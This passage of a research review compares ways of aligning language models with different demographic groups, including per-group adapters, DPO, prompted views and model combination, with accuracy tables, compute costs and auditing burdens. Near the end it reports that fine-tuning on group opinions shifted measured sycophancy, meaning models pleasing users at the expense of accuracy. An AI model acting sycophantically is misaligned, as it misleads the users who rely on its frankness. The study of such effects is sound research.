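| Llama 2 13B | 33.0% | 14.8% | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 29.4% | 25.1% | 42.7% |
| ChatGPT | 32.2% | 18.1% | 21.1% |

EthosAgents beat Modular Pluralism on all seven models, but Zhong and colleagues left the one-sentence instruction out of their comparison. The instruction's scores, which come from VITAL, were better than those of EthosAgents on four of the seven models. The large gains from EthosAgents were on the two Qwen models. Qwen2.5 7B also wrote the comments, so comments may help a main model more when they come from its own family.

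EthosAgents also had the lowest distance from the target answer distributions on every model. On Modular Pluralism's own test questions, its distance was 0.38, compared with 0.56 for Modular Pluralism. But the original Modular Pluralism paper reported a distance of 0.286 with the same main model. Zhong and colleagues used only the first 1,000 cases, and their setup may also have differed.

### Separate models against prompts

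*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) is the closest thing to a large test of per-group fine-tuning. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (a different Zhao from the one behind Group Preference Optimization) trained separate adapters for 13 US groups, such as Democrats, women and people with low incomes, on each of four base models. They compared these with a one-line prompt naming the group.

The training data started as Pew survey questions. A language model rewrote each question as a message from a user and wrote replies arguing for each answer. Each training pair matched a reply arguing for the group's most popular answer with a reply arguing for another answer. To score a model, the researchers checked which answer's replies it was most likely to write. The table covers questions on which the groups' most popular answers differed.

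| Method | Picks its own group's favourite | Picks another group's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| Prompt naming the group | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| Training on the preferred replies only | 37.7% | 30.3% |
| DPO | 40.6% | 28.0% |

The prompt barely separated the groups, while DPO moved each model towards its own group and slightly away from the others. If prompts for nurses and managers give nearly the same distribution, changing the weight each group gets in aggregation also has almost no effect. The comparison favoured DPO, though, because the prompt contained only a label, while the adapters learned from thousands of examples. Demographic Pluralism's prompts contain a life story and a written opinion, which probably steer the model more.

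Groups benefited unequally even when they had the same amount of training data. Men started with a better fit than women, but women gained about three times as much and overtook them. Democrats started ahead of Republicans and gained more, so the gap between them roughly doubled. Measuring only the most popular answer does not show whether a model represents disagreement within its group, and Zhao and colleagues do not claim that it does.

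### Free text and human raters

There is little evidence from people reading full replies. Two of Zhong's co-authors rated EthosAgents' replies, and their agreement was modest (0.378, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). *VISPA* (2026), which introduces a later method for the same benchmarks, used two annotators from outside the project. Both pairs judged which reply was more pluralistic. Members of the groups concerned were not asked in either evaluation whether a reply represented them.

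*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes a larger human study, in which 40 people made 502 judgments. It tested a method that changes how a DPO-trained model chooses its tokens, without further training. Raters preferred replies produced with the method to the same model's ordinary output 58.7% of the time. This shows that changing how a model generates text can produce replies people like better, but the study used general preferences and didn't involve groups.

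Combining models can also make performance much worse. *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model* (2025) tests merging the token scores of three versions of one model, taken from different stages of training. On a pluralism task, the three versions scored 32.2, 58.9 and 50.9 separately, and 23.9 together. These weren't models of different groups, but the result shows that a combination can score lower than its worst member. The methods in *MoCo* (2026), a software library with 26 ways of combining models, beat a single model in 61% of the settings tested, on average.

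In their October 2026 survey, Wu and Bodhwani found only four studies that met their criteria for testing whether replies cover a range of real people's views. All four looked at the population as a whole, not at countries or subgroups. Nobody seems to have asked members of different groups to compare replies from a model fine-tuned for their group with replies from a combined system. Ali and colleagues came close by training on different groups' ratings, but they used a language model to score the results.

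### What each approach costs

The table compares four designs. The memory figures use the earlier example of Llama 2 7B, which takes up 13 gigabytes, with adapters of 8 megabytes each.

| | One adapter per group | One shared adapter with group labels | Averaging prompted views | Combining tuned group models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group data | Feedback from every group | Feedback from many groups | None, but population statistics help | Feedback from every group |
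| Training runs | One per group | One | None | One per group |
| Memory for ten groups | 13.08 GB | About 13 GB | 13 GB | 13.08 GB |
| Model runs per token | One | One | One per view, or one if software picks a view at random | One per group, or one if software averages by picking a group at random |
| Access | Parameters, or a provider's tuning service | Parameters, or a provider's tuning service | Text is enough | Parameters for training, and token probabilities for multiplying |
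| Adding a group | Train an adapter | Name it in the prompt, or retrain | Write new views | Train an adapter and reset the weights |
| Removing a group | Delete its adapter | Retrain | Delete its views | Set its weight to zero |
| Auditing | Test every adapter | Test one model with every label | Read the views and check the weights | Test every adapter and the combination |

Zhao and colleagues used between 13,500 and 28,170 training pairs per group, all derived from that group's answers to between 450 and 939 survey questions. Demographic Pluralism needs no such data to run, but a developer still needs real answers to check whether its predictions are accurate.

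**Time.** Wu and colleagues timed four methods on one A100, a data-centre chip, for all 28,763 combinations of question and country.

| Method | Total time | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming the country | 14 minutes | 0.03 seconds |
| Modular Pluralism | 16.6 hours | 2.1 seconds |
| Demographic Pluralism | 17.2 hours | 2.2 seconds |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 20.4 hours | 2.6 seconds |

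The researchers didn't time fine-tuning. Once trained, a tuned model should answer about as quickly as the simple prompt, because it also needs only one short run per question. If training took ten hours on the same chip, fine-tuning would take less total computing time than averaging prompted views after about 17,000 predictions. For a few hundred predictions, averaging would use less.

Averaging takes less computation if it uses fewer views. In Wu and colleagues' tests, keeping only the five views with the largest population shares still beat Modular Pluralism in most settings, and using more than 20 to 30 brought little further improvement. They selected these views after generating all of them, so they haven't measured the time saved. A chatbot that only has to write a reply can use one randomly chosen view (see the section on averaging), but this shortcut doesn't work for multiplying.

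EthosAgents took 6.01 seconds to write its six comments, and Modular Pluralism's tuned community models took 6.11 seconds. Inventing the six people for EthosAgents takes additional time, though a developer could prepare them in advance and reuse them.

Combining token probabilities requires models with nearly the same vocabulary, as *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems* (2026) points out. Adapters trained on the same base model meet this condition, but models from different companies often don't.

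Commercial models are harder to use because some providers don't return token probabilities, and others may return them only for the few most likely tokens. Those few are usually enough for a multiple-choice question, but not for multiplying distributions over a whole vocabulary. Modular Pluralism could include ChatGPT because OpenAI's interface returned token probabilities at the time. Access can also vary by model, so a developer has to check what is available for the specific model.

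If a model doesn't provide probabilities, a developer can estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. With 100 samples, an estimated share near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. For averaging, one sample from each of 88 views gives about the same precision. Sampling error affects multiplying much more. An answer with a true probability of 2% is missing from 100 samples about 13% of the time, and multiplying by the resulting estimate of zero would rule it out.

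Prompted views are easy to audit because a developer can read each one, see which answers it favoured, and change its weight without running the model again. Reading them can reveal a crude stereotype, but it can't show whether the views are as common among real people as their weights in the average imply.

A developer has to test how an adapter behaves, including on subjects that weren't in its training data. Zhao and colleagues measured seven kinds of sycophancy, which means pleasing users at the expense of accuracy or frankness, using messages that revealed nothing about the user's identity. Training on a group's opinions changed sycophancy too, and the changes differed between groups. Some measures rose while others fell, so a single average would have hidden much of the change. Testing 13 groups on all seven measures takes 91 measurements for each base model, and the developer has to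 repeat them whenever the base model changes.
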